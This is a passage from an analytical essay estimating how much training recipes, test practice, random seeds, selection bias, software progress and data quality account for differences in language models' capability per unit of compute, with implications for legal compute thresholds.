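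They then trained every model on the same practice questions, about 100,000 from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. This took very little compute compared with the original training, but the newer models' advantage fell to half a point on each test, which was not statistically significant. The older models gained far more from the practice, presumably because the newer ones had already had some similar training.

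Two further experiments support this explanation. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave the practice only to older models, those models scored 9 points higher on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K than the same models without it, similar to the gap between newer and older models. They also changed the format of MMLU by checking which answer's text a model gave the highest probability as a continuation of the question, instead of asking it to pick a letter. The newer models' advantage almost disappeared, without any extra training, so it probably came from being better at multiple choice rather than from memorising the questions or knowing more facts.

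Practice also made compute a much better guide to scores. Among the older models, compute explained 63 per cent of the variation in MMLU scores before practice and 95 per cent after 64,000 practice examples. We can convert these shares into a spread. If s is the standard deviation of log₁₀ compute across the models, and R² is the share of variation that compute explains, then

standard deviation of recipes, in orders of magnitude = s × √((1 − R²)/R²)

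The slope cancels out of this formula, which avoids the problem in the previous table. If s is about 1, which is roughly right for models of such different sizes, an R² of 0.95 gives 0.23 orders of magnitude, which makes the factor between the 10th and 90th percentiles about 4. For all 56 models after practice, R² is 0.989 on MMLU and 0.958 on GSM8K, using a fitted curve that allows for guessing by the weakest models. These values give factors of about 1.9 and 3.4.

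Applying the formula to the 63 per cent and attributing the whole change to practice would be wrong, because many of the older models scored at chance level before practice, and a straight line fits such scores badly regardless of the training recipes. Still, models with equal preparation differ by a factor of two to four, which is far below 41.

*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) later tested the idea much more widely, fine-tuning 61 models separately for each of 24 benchmarks. Two benchmarks typically ranked about 76 per cent of pairs of models in the same order before fine-tuning and about 88 per cent afterwards (reported as a rise in Kendall's τ from 0.52 to 0.76). The share of variation in scores that a single underlying factor could explain rose from 70 to 86 per cent, and that factor increased with training compute.

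Much of the disagreement between benchmarks about which model is better therefore seems to come from unequal preparation. Some recipes may still be better than others, because a better recipe could raise a model's scores on all 24 benchmarks and the rankings would still agree. How well a base model predicted ordinary text before fine-tuning was a good guide to how it ranked afterwards, which suggests that there were already real differences between the models.

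Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose giving every model practice before comparing them, rather than treating practice as cheating. They compare it to altitude training, which gave some runners an advantage at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The organisers didn't ban altitude training, and athletes came to see it as a good way to train.

How much of the spread is real seems to depend on what the models practised. Skill at picking the right letter in a multiple-choice test is of little use outside exams, so it is fair to call that part of the MMLU gap an artefact. But a model that has practised on hundreds of thousands of maths problems can solve more of them, and users will notice the difference. For judging what someone could make a model do, it is better to compare models after equal preparation, because an ability that a little fine-tuning can add was nearly there already.

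Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found similar patterns on MMLU-Pro and among 36 instruction-tuned and chat models, but Zhang and colleagues tested no model larger than 14 billion parameters. Many benchmarks come without practice material, and some companies make it hard to fine-tune their models. Nobody has shown that a short round of practice would equalise the leading models of 2026.

### Luck in training

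Two training runs with the same recipe give slightly different models. A random seed sets the network's starting parameters and sometimes the order of the training data.

The most direct measurement, now a little old, comes from *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (Madaan, Singh and colleagues, 2024), which trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their starting parameters. The standard deviation of their scores was 0.57 percentage points on MMLU and 0.21 on HellaSwag, a common-sense test with about 10,000 questions. It was larger on small tests: 1.11 points on HumanEval, which has 164 problems, and 2.15 on COPA, a test of cause and effect with 100 questions.

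These differences are small. In the middle of the MMLU-Pro scale, 0.57 points corresponds to less than a 10 per cent change in compute, while one standard deviation in the 809-model study corresponds to a factor of 4.3. The limited number of questions matters more than the seed. For a single model in this experiment, the 95 per cent margin of error on HumanEval was about plus or minus 4 points.

Scores also vary during a single run. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) saved 30 versions of a 1-billion-parameter model near the end of its training. The highest and lowest scores on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, differed by 1.7 points. They also trained 20 models to compare this variation with the effects of starting parameters and data order. Benchmarks with more of one kind of noise tended to have more of the others, so developers can estimate the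 noise from the variation within one run instead of repeating the run.

But averages can hide large differences in particular skills. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small networks to add numbers and tested them on longer numbers than they had seen in training. At many sizes, networks that differed only in their random seed fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly failed. Larger networks succeeded more often.

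Zhao and colleagues found something similar in a real language model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-0.5B. Training it from scratch 80 times would have taken too much compute, so they made 80 copies, replaced part of the final layers in each with different random numbers, and trained the copies further. When MMLU-style questions made up 10 per cent of the new training data, some copies learned to answer in the right format and others scored close to zero. With more than 20 per cent, all 80 learned the format. The larger Qwen2.5-1.5B learned it reliably with 10 per cent.

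Later work also found that results can vary with the random seed. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) followed ten seeds at each of five model sizes, up to 410 million parameters, and found that some abilities appeared suddenly and at random points in training. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark scores across eight seeds at 1.3 billion parameters, although HellaSwag scores were fairly stable. At 3 billion parameters, *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) repeated one experiment with three seeds. The large gains on HellaSwag appeared with every seed, but a small effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points.

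Luck in training therefore adds almost nothing to the spread in general ability, but it can greatly affect a single skill that a model is only just large enough to learn. It is hard to know whether this happens at the frontier, because developers rarely repeat a training run that costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Developers choose their compute

Even if every number were exact, a regression could separate compute from recipe only if the two were unrelated after accounting for the other controls. That may not hold, because developers do not choose their compute at random.

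Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that earlier estimates of software progress may be affected by selection bias. A company can test its recipe in small experiments before it decides how much to spend on the main run, so the size of the run may depend on how good the recipe is. Companies with the most data and chips may also have the best engineers, in which case better recipes go with larger runs. But a company with a better recipe may also find that a modest run is enough to lead the market, and choose not to spend more.

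If larger runs tend to use better training recipes, the regression attributes some of the recipes' effect to compute, which makes the slope too steep and the spread look too narrow. If the better recipes are mostly in smaller runs, the slope is too shallow and the spread will usually look too wide.

Whitfill used the dataset sizes and dates of real models to simulate how estimates of progress change when recipe quality is correlated with the logarithm of dataset size. The true rate of progress in the simulation was 45 per cent a year. The regression gave 16.5 per cent when the correlation was 0.5 and 93 per cent when it was −0.5. Whitfill warns against taking the exact size of these errors seriously, because it depends on how much recipes are assumed to vary.

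The same reasoning applies to the spread. Let q be the true standard deviation of recipes and s that of compute, both in orders of magnitude, and let ρ be the correlation between them. Then

measured spread = q × √(1 − ρ²) / (1 + ρq/s)

A q of 0.63 corresponds to a true factor of 41, and an s of 0.95 fits the range of compute in the MMLU-Pro study. With these values, the factor would appear to be 11 if the correlation were 0.5 and about 120 if it were −0.5.

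Some evidence suggests that better recipes go with smaller training runs, but it isn't conclusive. Whitfill compares two estimates of how fast the error in predicting text falls with more data. The exponent was about 0.37 in controlled experiments, which keep the recipe fixed, and about 0.04 in the observational study that Whitfill criticises. We would expect the observational slope to be too shallow if better recipes went with smaller runs, but the two kinds of study also differ in many other ways. GPT-5 is an example of the same pattern. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5 because better post-training had made a smaller run good enough, though one company's choice doesn't settle the question for the whole industry.

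Release decisions also affect which models are measured. A company can choose not to release a poor model, so the worst recipes are missing from the data. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 despite its weaknesses. Josh You of Epoch AI says in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Claude model. Similarly disappointing models that were never released would extend the lower end of the distribution. Companies can also withhold strong models, which would hide part of the upper end. Both practices make the spread among released models narrower than the spread among all training runs.

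### The part that survives

None of these errors can make the spread disappear. The differences in scores are far larger than the noise, and correcting the guessed model sizes would probably still leave a spread of around 30-fold on MMLU-Pro for models as their developers released them. That estimate is based on a slope of 0.79, and would be closer to 12-fold at the steeper slope for small models.

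Much of the measured spread seems to come from differences in how much the models practiced for the tests. When base models get the same practice, the 10th and 90th percentiles differ by a factor of only about two to four, though researchers have tested this only on older, mostly small models. Epoch AI's seven known cases give a factor of 8, which is between that range and the full measured spread. An intermediate value makes sense for strong models compared on several benchmarks without equal practice.

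About one order of magnitude therefore seems a reasonable estimate of the spread in general ability among released models, and perhaps half an order of magnitude would remain if the models had equal practice. The factor of 530 for large models is probably due more to a badly measured slope than to differences in their training recipes. For a single skill, there is too little evidence to rule out a much wider spread.

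## How much wider is the spread between models of different years?

OpenAI used about as much compute to train gpt-oss-20b, released in August 2025, as it had used for GPT-3 in 2020, but the newer model scores far higher on MMLU. Epoch AI calculates from this pair, and from how MMLU scores rise with compute among OpenAI's models, that the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of two to five every year. Over five years that compounds to a factor of roughly 30 to 3,000, which is more than the factor of about ten between strong and weak training recipes at a single date.

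Two models trained with the same compute can differ in capability for two reasons. At any given time, some developers have better training recipes than others, which produces the spread among models of the same date. The whole field also improves, so a typical 2026 model gets more out of each operation than a typical 2024 model did. This drift is usually called software progress, meaning the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed capability.

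Every year after a legal compute threshold takes effect, developers can do more with the same amount of compute. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, concludes that regulators would have to lower the threshold as training became more efficient. It adds that dangerous models might eventually need so little compute that developers could train them on small clusters nobody monitors.

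### Estimates of the drift

Published estimates range from about 3× to about 60× per year. The highest comes from a December 2025 analysis by the researcher Aaron Scher. The most recent figure in the table is the personal best guess of Anson Ho, who writes for Epoch AI.

| Estimate | Basis | Factor per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 231 models up to 2023, pre-training only | 3 | 1.8–5.3 |
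| Mertens and colleagues, 2026 | 809 models, late 2022 to early 2025 | 3.5 | 1.4–11 across samples |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Leading models on the 38-benchmark scale | 6 | 1–50 |
| Scher, 2025 | Cheapest model to reach each score, 2023 to 2025 | 16 or 60 | 2–30,000 across scores |
| Anson Ho for Epoch AI, 2026 | Judgement based on the literature | 10 | 2–50 |

The first estimate is mainly of historical interest. Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given performance in predicting text halved about every 8 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The often-quoted improvement by a factor of three a year comes from this study. It covers only pre-training, the main run on text, and ends before reasoning models appeared. When Ho returned to the estimate in 2026, newer data had widened the interval to a factor of between 1.5 and 64 a year. The *International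 AI Safety Report 2026* still gives a low figure, a factor of two to six a year, citing a 2024 study.

Mertens and colleagues report a 7.5-fold gain between their first period, which ends in September 2023, and their last, which begins in July 2024. They don't give a yearly rate, but the midpoints of the two periods are about 20 months apart, so the gain works out to about 3.5-fold a year. On the MATH Level 5 problems, the gain was 11-fold, or about 4.4-fold a year.

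The coefficients imply that the gain had already reached 7.8-fold by the middle period, from October 2023 to June 2024, and then stopped growing. Among the 122 models from major developers, the total gain was only 2.2-fold and not statistically significant. Among the larger half of those models, the gain was about 50-fold, but that group's unusually shallow slope inflates every factor calculated from it.

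Practice for the tests accounted for most of the newer models' advantage in the experiments by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues. Developers began to report such practice just as the middle period began, so it may partly explain this timing. If it does, abilities that models can't gain from a little practice may have improved more slowly than the scores.

Recipes improve within each period, and this drift could also have inflated the factor of 41. Mertens and colleagues checked this by repeating the regression with separate terms for each quarter. The share of variation attributed to individual models barely changed, so most of the spread does seem to come from differences between models from around the same time.

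Ho and colleagues used a different method. They assumed that

capability = k × ln(C) + b

where k is the scaling slope and b is the quality of the recipe. They took k from the three Llama families, which average 0.168, and calculated b for every other model from its capability and compute. Among models at the frontier of capability, leaving out distilled ones (those trained on a stronger model's outputs), b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

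e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

The slope is again in the exponent, so the estimate depends heavily on which Llama family the slope comes from. The Llama 2 slope gives a factor of 4 per year and the Llama 3.1 slope gives a factor of 20, with confidence intervals that range from 1 to 50.

They also estimated k from all models with known compute instead of from single families. This gave a steeper slope of 0.22 and a yearly rate of only 2.7, which is probably too low. Later models tend to have both more compute and better recipes, so the slope of a line fitted to all of them includes some of the software progress as well as the effect of compute.

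Ho's own estimate of ten times a year is meant to include post-training, which the other estimates only partly capture. Ho acknowledges that the evidence is weak. The 2024 study assumed that all developers had equally good software at the same time, which Ho now calls clearly false. The spread among models from the same date also contradicts that assumption. If Whitfill is right about selection bias, the true rate could be much slower or faster, and models tuned to do well on benchmarks make progress look faster than it is.

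If efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3's recipe would have to be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, since the two models came out almost six years apart. Ho doubts that new algorithms alone could explain such a large gain, and suggests that much of it came from better data and from methods that help more at larger scale.

The disagreement has not narrowed since. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) found that published estimates differ by an order of magnitude. Tadepalli combined four estimates into a rate of about 2.5 times a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. Tadepalli gave half the weight to the falling cost of running models, because the paper is about how much work AI researchers could do with a fixed stock of chips, so the result is not a direct estimate of training efficiency and doesn't refute the higher figures.

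Gains in training efficiency over a few months can be too small to detect. DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose recipes look almost equally efficient, came out only four months apart. A sixfold annual gain in efficiency would have added only two or three points on the Epoch Capabilities Index in that time, well within the error range of a single score.

### Why catching up is faster

The higher estimates mostly measure something different. Researchers measure progress at the frontier by estimating how much compute last year's recipe would have needed to match this year's best model. They have to extrapolate, because nobody used last year's recipe to train a model with that much compute. They measure catching up by looking for later models that matched an earlier model's capability with less compute, which is simpler because all of these models exist.

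Scher estimated how quickly the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls. The analysis took compute figures from Epoch AI's database and measured capability with the Intelligence Index, an average of results on several benchmarks that the company Artificial Analysis runs. For each score of 5, 10, 15 and so on, Scher listed the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and fitted a line to their compute over time. The median line fell by a factor of 16 a year, and an average that gave more weight to the better-documented scores fell by a factor of nearly 60. After considering other evidence, Scher estimated that the compute needed falls by a factor of about 20 a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200.

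Catching up should be faster because, once a capable model exists, developers can use its outputs to train smaller ones. Epoch AI notes that this reduces the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability but does not let a developer go beyond that level with the same compute. Competitors also learn that the level is achievable, and often something about how the first developer reached it.

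The spread among models of the same date also contributes to the measured fall in the compute needed to reach a given score. The first model to reach that score may have combined a mediocre recipe with a great deal of compute, while the model that later sets the record for low compute is likely to have one of the best recipes available. The drop in compute between them includes the difference between a mediocre and an excellent recipe, as well as any progress in the meantime. Even if recipes stopped improving, the record could keep falling for a while as more developers tried to reach the score.

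In the data from Mertens and colleagues, the average line moved by a factor of 7.5, while the least compute that any major developer needed to score 15 per cent fell 50-fold. With small developers included, it fell about 8,000-fold. The first model passed that score in January 2023 and the data end in March 2025, so the least compute needed fell at least 6-fold a year for major developers and 60-fold a year with small developers included, compared with 3.5-fold a year for the average.

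Annual rates calculated from very short intervals can be absurd. Ho points out that GPT-5 had a fivefold saving in compute over Grok 4, released about a month earlier, which would compound to a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million, over a year. The saving mostly reflects the difference between two companies' recipes.

Catching up is more relevant to a law that aims to cover models with a particular dangerous capability, because the concern is how soon someone can reach that capability with less compute than the threshold. But a catch-up rate already includes some of the spread between models of the same date, so multiplying 60 times a year by that full spread would count some differences twice.

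### The argument over outliers

One critic of Scher's analysis argued that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 were driving the results. Both had a reputation for using a lot of compute to make up for inefficient recipes, so later models could easily match them with less. The critic thought two separate rates would be more informative, one for catching up with models like these and one for catching up with the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models.

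The critic also argued that the method is unreliable because its results vary so widely. Depending on the score and on which compute estimates Scher included, the yearly factor ranged from 1.15 to over 19,000, and in one version with Grok 4 it reached 10¹⁶.

In response to the first point, Scher reran the analysis without the two models. The weighted average fell from 57 to 44 times a year and the median stayed at 16. The critic accepted that the original claim had been wrong, but noted that one model, Grok 3, probably caused most of the change in the average. On the second point, Scher agreed that nobody should trust any particular number from the method, but said that even most of the lower results were well above three times a year.

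The median seems the better figure, since one extreme line can't move it much. It also agrees fairly well with a similar check by Ho and colleagues, who grouped models into narrow bands of capability and found rates from 2 to 400 times a year, with a median of about 10. They considered that method quite unreliable too.

Other weaknesses affect every line, so taking the median doesn't remove them. Later models are more likely to have been trained for the tests, and many of them reason at length before answering, which replaces some training compute with compute when the model is used. There is also an error in the other direction, because Scher had no good compute estimates for many closed models, some of which may have reached a given score earlier and with less compute than the models in the data.

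By the end, the two sides were fairly close. The critic agreed that three times a year was too low a rate for catching up, and made a forecast that implied about 13 times a year.

### A forecast that nobody can score

Scher also predicted that by 29 September 2026 some model would reach 65 on the Intelligence Index with about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP of training. This is a twentieth of the estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which was released on 29 September 2025 and scored 65.9. Scher's 80 per cent interval ran from 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The critic predicted 3 × 10²³ FLOP, with a narrower interval.

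The index has changed too much to tell who was right, and by August 2026 a score of 65 no longer meant what it had a year before. In January 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the version Scher had used. VentureBeat reported that the new version dropped three well-known benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, and according to The Decoder the top score fell from 73 to 50. In June Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the tests again and gave more weight to tasks in which models act as agents. On 6 August it announced another update and reported that the highest-scoring model, Claude Opus 5, scored only 63.

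Small models did improve quickly in the meantime. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 small models* (2026) gives Alibaba's Qwen3.5 9B a score of 32 in March, compared with 17 for a Qwen3 model of nearly the same size. Willison (2026) pointed out in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* that the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model came within one point of a DeepSeek model with 1.7 trillion parameters.

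But a small model can still take a lot of compute to train. A model that uses all of its 27 billion parameters for each token could train on only about 1.2 trillion tokens before exceeding 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Training it on 18 trillion tokens, as many as Qwen 2.5 used, would take 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, not much less than DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp took. So these scores can't show whether the forecast is right either.

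### Two models, two years apart

Suppose two developers each train a model with 10²⁴ FLOP, one in 2024 and the other in 2026, and each uses a typical recipe for its time. If training efficiency triples every year, the newer recipe is 3² = 9 times as efficient as the older one. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, the factor is 36, and if it grows tenfold, the factor is 100.

These factors can be set against a spread of ten between the 10th and 90th percentiles within one date, which is about what remains after allowing for the known errors:

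| Drift per year | Typical 2026 recipe against typical 2024 recipe | 90th percentile of 2026 against 10th percentile of 2024 | 10th to 90th percentile, two years of models pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 times | 9 | 90 | 17 |
| 6 times | 36 | 360 | 36 |
| 10 times | 100 | 1,000 | 70 |

The last column assumes that developers release models at a steady pace over the two years and that recipes at any one date follow a normal distribution. If the spread within one date were 41 instead of 10, the pooled spread would be about 58, 100 and 165 at the three rates.

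If drift is threefold a year, it takes about two years to equal a tenfold spread among models of the same date. At sixfold a year it takes about 15 months, and at tenfold, one year. Comparing models released within a few months of each other therefore excludes most of the drift, while differences in a sample that covers several years may reflect drift more than anything else.

An older model can still have the better recipe. With a tenfold spread and a threefold drift per year, this would happen in about one in 24 pairs of models released two years apart. With a 41-fold spread and the same drift, it would happen in about one in seven.

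A legal compute threshold can be too high both because recipes improve over time and because some recipes are better than others from the same year. Suppose lawmakers set the threshold at the compute a typical 2024 recipe needs to reach some dangerous capability. A recipe at the 90th percentile needs about a third as much, so for a developer using it, the threshold is already three times too high on the day it takes effect. Two years later, the threshold is about 28 times too high for a developer at that percentile if the compute needed falls threefold each year, 114 times if it falls sixfold, and 316 times if it falls tenfold.

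## How much of the spread comes from training data?

A token takes the same compute to train on whether it comes from a textbook or a page of spam. Two developers who use the same architecture and compute can therefore end up with different models if one chose better text.

Most training text starts as web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive. Developers extract the text, remove duplicates, filter out pages they consider low-quality, and mix in other sources such as code and scientific papers. Many also have a language model rewrite existing text or write new text. Each of these steps can change how much a model learns from a given amount of compute.

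### The argument that progress is mostly data

According to Anson Ho of Epoch AI, the AI researcher Beren Millidge has made the best argument that most software progress comes from better data. In August 2025, Millidge argued that the usual term, "algorithmic progress", is misleading because researchers apply it to all improvement that compute doesn't explain, and much of that improvement comes from data.

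Millidge's main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which has nearly the same architecture and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 but performs far better. Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on ordinary web pages. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on more text, including a great deal of synthetic maths, code and question-answering, which is much closer to what people test models on. The effect of training data is easy to miss because nobody releases a new, large model trained on old data.

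AI companies' spending also suggests that training data matters. Ho notes that Surge AI, which sells training data to AI companies, had revenue of over $1 billion, and that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data. This spending shows that companies value data, but not how much compute it saves them.

Millidge also proposed training models with old and new recipes on both old and new data, using the same compute, to see whether changing the recipe or the data matters more.

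### Seven years of recipes and seven years of data

Researchers ran almost exactly this test in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they picked one published model recipe (the architecture, optimiser and training settings, but not the data) and one public text collection. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The collections run from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, a much larger collection that its makers filtered with a trained classifier.

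The researchers trained combinations of the two at five compute budgets, from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. At each budget they tried several model sizes to find the best balance between parameters and tokens. All the models had the same tokeniser, which splits text into tokens, and the same maximum input length. They were scored on OLMES, a suite of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice.

They then asked how much less compute a newer recipe or collection needed to match the 2019 one:

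| Improvement, 2019 to 2025 | Factor per year | Factor over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Better data | 1.51 | 12 |
| Better model recipe | 1.24 | 3.7 |
| Both together | 1.57 | about 15 |

Data saved about three times as much compute as model recipes did. On a logarithmic scale, which is fairer for factors that multiply, data accounts for about two thirds of the combined gain. Millidge was right that data mattered more, but model recipes still made a substantial difference.

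The researchers concluded that improvements in model recipes and in training data are mostly independent. They trained all 49 combinations at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and predicted each score by adding one number for the recipe to one for the data. This explained 88 per cent of the variation in scores. The other 12 per cent includes noise, since each combination was trained only once, but this remainder may not be small compared with the contribution of model recipes.

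However, multiplying separately measured savings in compute can greatly overstate the total. If the savings from the recipe and the data were independent, they would multiply to about 44, but the newest recipe with the newest data was only about 15 times as efficient as the oldest pair, possibly because both improvements help less at the smaller amounts of compute where the new pair already matches the old one.

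The choice of tests also matters. Models trained on the Pile, a collection of 22 sources that include medical papers, patents, legal opinions and code, scored much worse than models trained on the older OpenWebText. The researchers think this is because OLMES tests ordinary English prose, so knowing about patents does little to raise a model's score. The collections might have ranked quite differently on a coding benchmark.

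The largest budget was about a hundred-thousandth of the compute used for Olmo 3 32B. The researchers warn that some improvements to model recipes only help large models, and that small models may benefit especially from clean data because they have little capacity to waste. They tuned the learning rate but few other settings, so the factor for model recipes is less certain than its error bars suggest. They also did not study synthetic text or data from human experts, which are central to Millidge's argument.

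### Why loss hardly registers better data

An important objection to Millidge's argument is that Epoch AI's often-quoted estimate of threefold progress a year is based on loss, the error in predicting a fixed set of text. Choosing better training data does little to reduce that error. A model trained on clear explanations may become much better at answering science questions without becoming better at predicting typical web pages, many of which are not clear explanations.

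*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) cites an earlier finding that filtering with a quality classifier can improve benchmark scores without reducing loss, even on high-quality text. In the September experiment, benchmark scores and loss also disagreed for one model recipe, GPT-NeoX. At the largest budget, it scored below GPT-2 on the benchmarks but was better at predicting a collection of educational web pages.

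If the objection is right, better data cannot explain much of the threefold estimate, and most of the benefits of better data are additional to it. Millidge's argument applies better to estimates based on benchmark scores, such as the sixfold rate from Ho and colleagues. Ho is not convinced that it accounts for even these estimates, because some of the benchmark studies tried to leave out distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress.

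### Which steps make the difference

The September experiment compared whole datasets, so it cannot show which steps in preparing data matter most. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) tested many of these steps separately. They started with 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl and kept the training recipe fixed at each model size, so that only the data changed. Their main score is an average over 22 tests, scaled so that random guessing scores zero.

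We can convert their results into compute because they trained on some of the same collections at two sizes. Ten times the compute raised the score by 7.6 to 9.4 points, depending on the collection. At 8.5 points, the factors are roughly:

| Change in the data | Score before | Score after | Compute-equivalent factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract the text from web pages with a better tool | 20.7 | 24.5 | 2.8 |
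| Use RefinedWeb instead of C4, an older web collection | 34.2 | 36.9 | 2.1 |
| Add a quality filter to RefinedWeb | 27.5 | 30.2 | 2.1 |
| Model that filter on instructions and explanations, not Wikipedia | 35.7 | 41.0 | 4.2 |
| Mix Wikipedia, books, code and papers into C4 | 23.7 | 25.9 | 1.8 |
| Mix the same sources into the best filtered collection | 31.1 | 29.9 | 0.7 |

The rows overlap and come from models of two sizes, so the factors should not be multiplied together.

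The quality filter is a simple classifier. It learns to tell examples of good text from random web pages, then scores every document, and the developer keeps the top 10 per cent. The choice of good examples makes a big difference. A mixture of instruction-and-answer examples and popular posts from Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" forum worked much better than Wikipedia, which seems an obvious choice. Li and colleagues found human judgements of quality to be of limited use.

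The last two rows show that how much a step helps depends on the rest of the data. Adding Wikipedia and books to C4 helped as much as nearly doubling the compute, but adding them to DCLM-Baseline, the best filtered collection, made results slightly worse.

With 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, a model trained on C4 scored 34.2 and one trained on DCLM-Baseline scored 44.1. Interpolating between the two model sizes suggests that DCLM-Baseline would have reached 34.2 with about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, making it 11 times as compute-efficient. Extrapolating C4's trend to 44.1 instead gives a factor of 20. Another run with the same type of filter scored 41.0, which would lower the first estimate from 11 to about 9.

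C4 comes from a 2019 crawl, so this is close to the factor of 12 that the September experiment found for data, but at over 500 times the compute. The large benefit from data is therefore probably not limited to tiny models, though both results rely heavily on multiple-choice tests.

Removing duplicates seems to help less. Pythia, a family of open research models, was trained on the Pile both with and without its duplicates. *Cerebras-GPT* (Dey, Gosal and colleagues, 2023) tested both versions on seven tasks. By those scores, deduplication helped about as much as using 1.5 times the compute at 2.8 billion parameters and 1.1 times at 6.9 billion, and it made almost no difference at 12 billion. Each version was trained only once at each size, so the decline could partly be noise.

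### Text that resembles the tests

A filter modelled on instructions and explanations probably works well partly because benchmarks consist of questions and answers. Mizrahi and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* by selecting web documents similar to the benchmarks' training questions, not the ones in the final tests.

Across ten benchmarks, their selection method was 4.7 times as efficient as using no quality filter and 1.8 to 2.8 times as efficient as the best existing filters. The advantage over unfiltered text ranged from 1.8 times on WinoGrande to 10.4 times on ARC-Easy's school science questions. The researchers suggest that selection helps most when useful facts are concentrated in particular documents.

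The model whose data targeted the original ten benchmarks did worse on 39 others, averaging 44.2 compared with 46.3 for a model trained on DCLM-Baseline. Part of its measured advantage was therefore a shift in what it was good at. Choosing data to target benchmarks is a milder form of the test practice that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues studied, so the benefits of data and of practice overlap.

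Training data can have a very large effect on a single skill. Mizrahi and colleagues also trained 7-billion-parameter models, each with about 5.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, on text selected for one benchmark at a time. The model trained on text selected for MMLU scored 53.0 per cent on MMLU, while the one trained on text selected for Lambada, a test of predicting a passage's last word, scored 26.2 per cent, hardly better than random guessing.

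Later data selection methods still produce gains. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) reports average factors of 1.27 to 2.42 over other selection methods on six benchmarks. These gains are much smaller than those from replacing a 2019 collection, as expected when the alternatives are already good.

### Does the advantage last at larger scale?

A strict filter leaves less text to train on. The top 10 per cent of one collection that Mizrahi and colleagues used contains only 630 billion tokens, while companies commonly train on 15 trillion or more. A company that filters this strictly has to find more text or repeat what it has many times.

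Mizrahi and colleagues found that the best filter became looser as compute grew. Keeping the top 3 per cent worked best at 10²⁰ FLOP, and they project that keeping 30 per cent would be best at 10²³. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) reports similar experiments with a different filter, which showed no clear trend after allowing for noise. It suggests that extrapolation explains the disagreement.

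Mohri and colleagues tested whether filtering still helps when compute is plentiful. They compared 670 million tokens of unfiltered Common Crawl with five filtered versions, training models for increasing numbers of passes through the text. Unfiltered text gave the worst results when compute was low, but the best results when models had at least 330 million parameters and enough training. Larger models also improved when given extra documents with the words in random order, perhaps because they could still learn which words tend to occur together.

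This is weak evidence against filtering today, because Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on all 240 trillion tokens of unfiltered text would overtake training on RefinedWeb at around 10³⁰ FLOP, about 2,000 times as much as the largest known training run. But the advantage of a strict filter could shrink well before that point.

The ranking of collections can also change with scale. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models on 25 collections, using 14 model sizes and three random seeds. The better of two collections at 150 million parameters was also the better one at 1 billion about 80 per cent of the time. The collections' scaling curves often appeared to cross, though it was hard to tell real crossings from noise. The paper reports no compute-equivalent factors.

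### The Gopher comparison

DeepMind's Gopher models, described in 2021, appeared to match the HellaSwag scores of Pythia and Cerebras-GPT, both from 2023, with roughly a tenth of the compute. No single method in DeepMind's paper obviously explained the difference. One participant in the debate over algorithmic progress cited Gopher as evidence of a large gain without distillation or synthetic data.

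Most of that gap comes from how the researchers scored the test. In HellaSwag, a model chooses the best of four endings to a short passage. One scoring method picks the ending the model gives the highest total probability, which disadvantages long endings. Another divides each ending's log-probability by its length. Dey and colleagues use total probability in their main results, while Hoffmann, Li and colleagues (2021) adjust for length when they test Gopher in *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models*.

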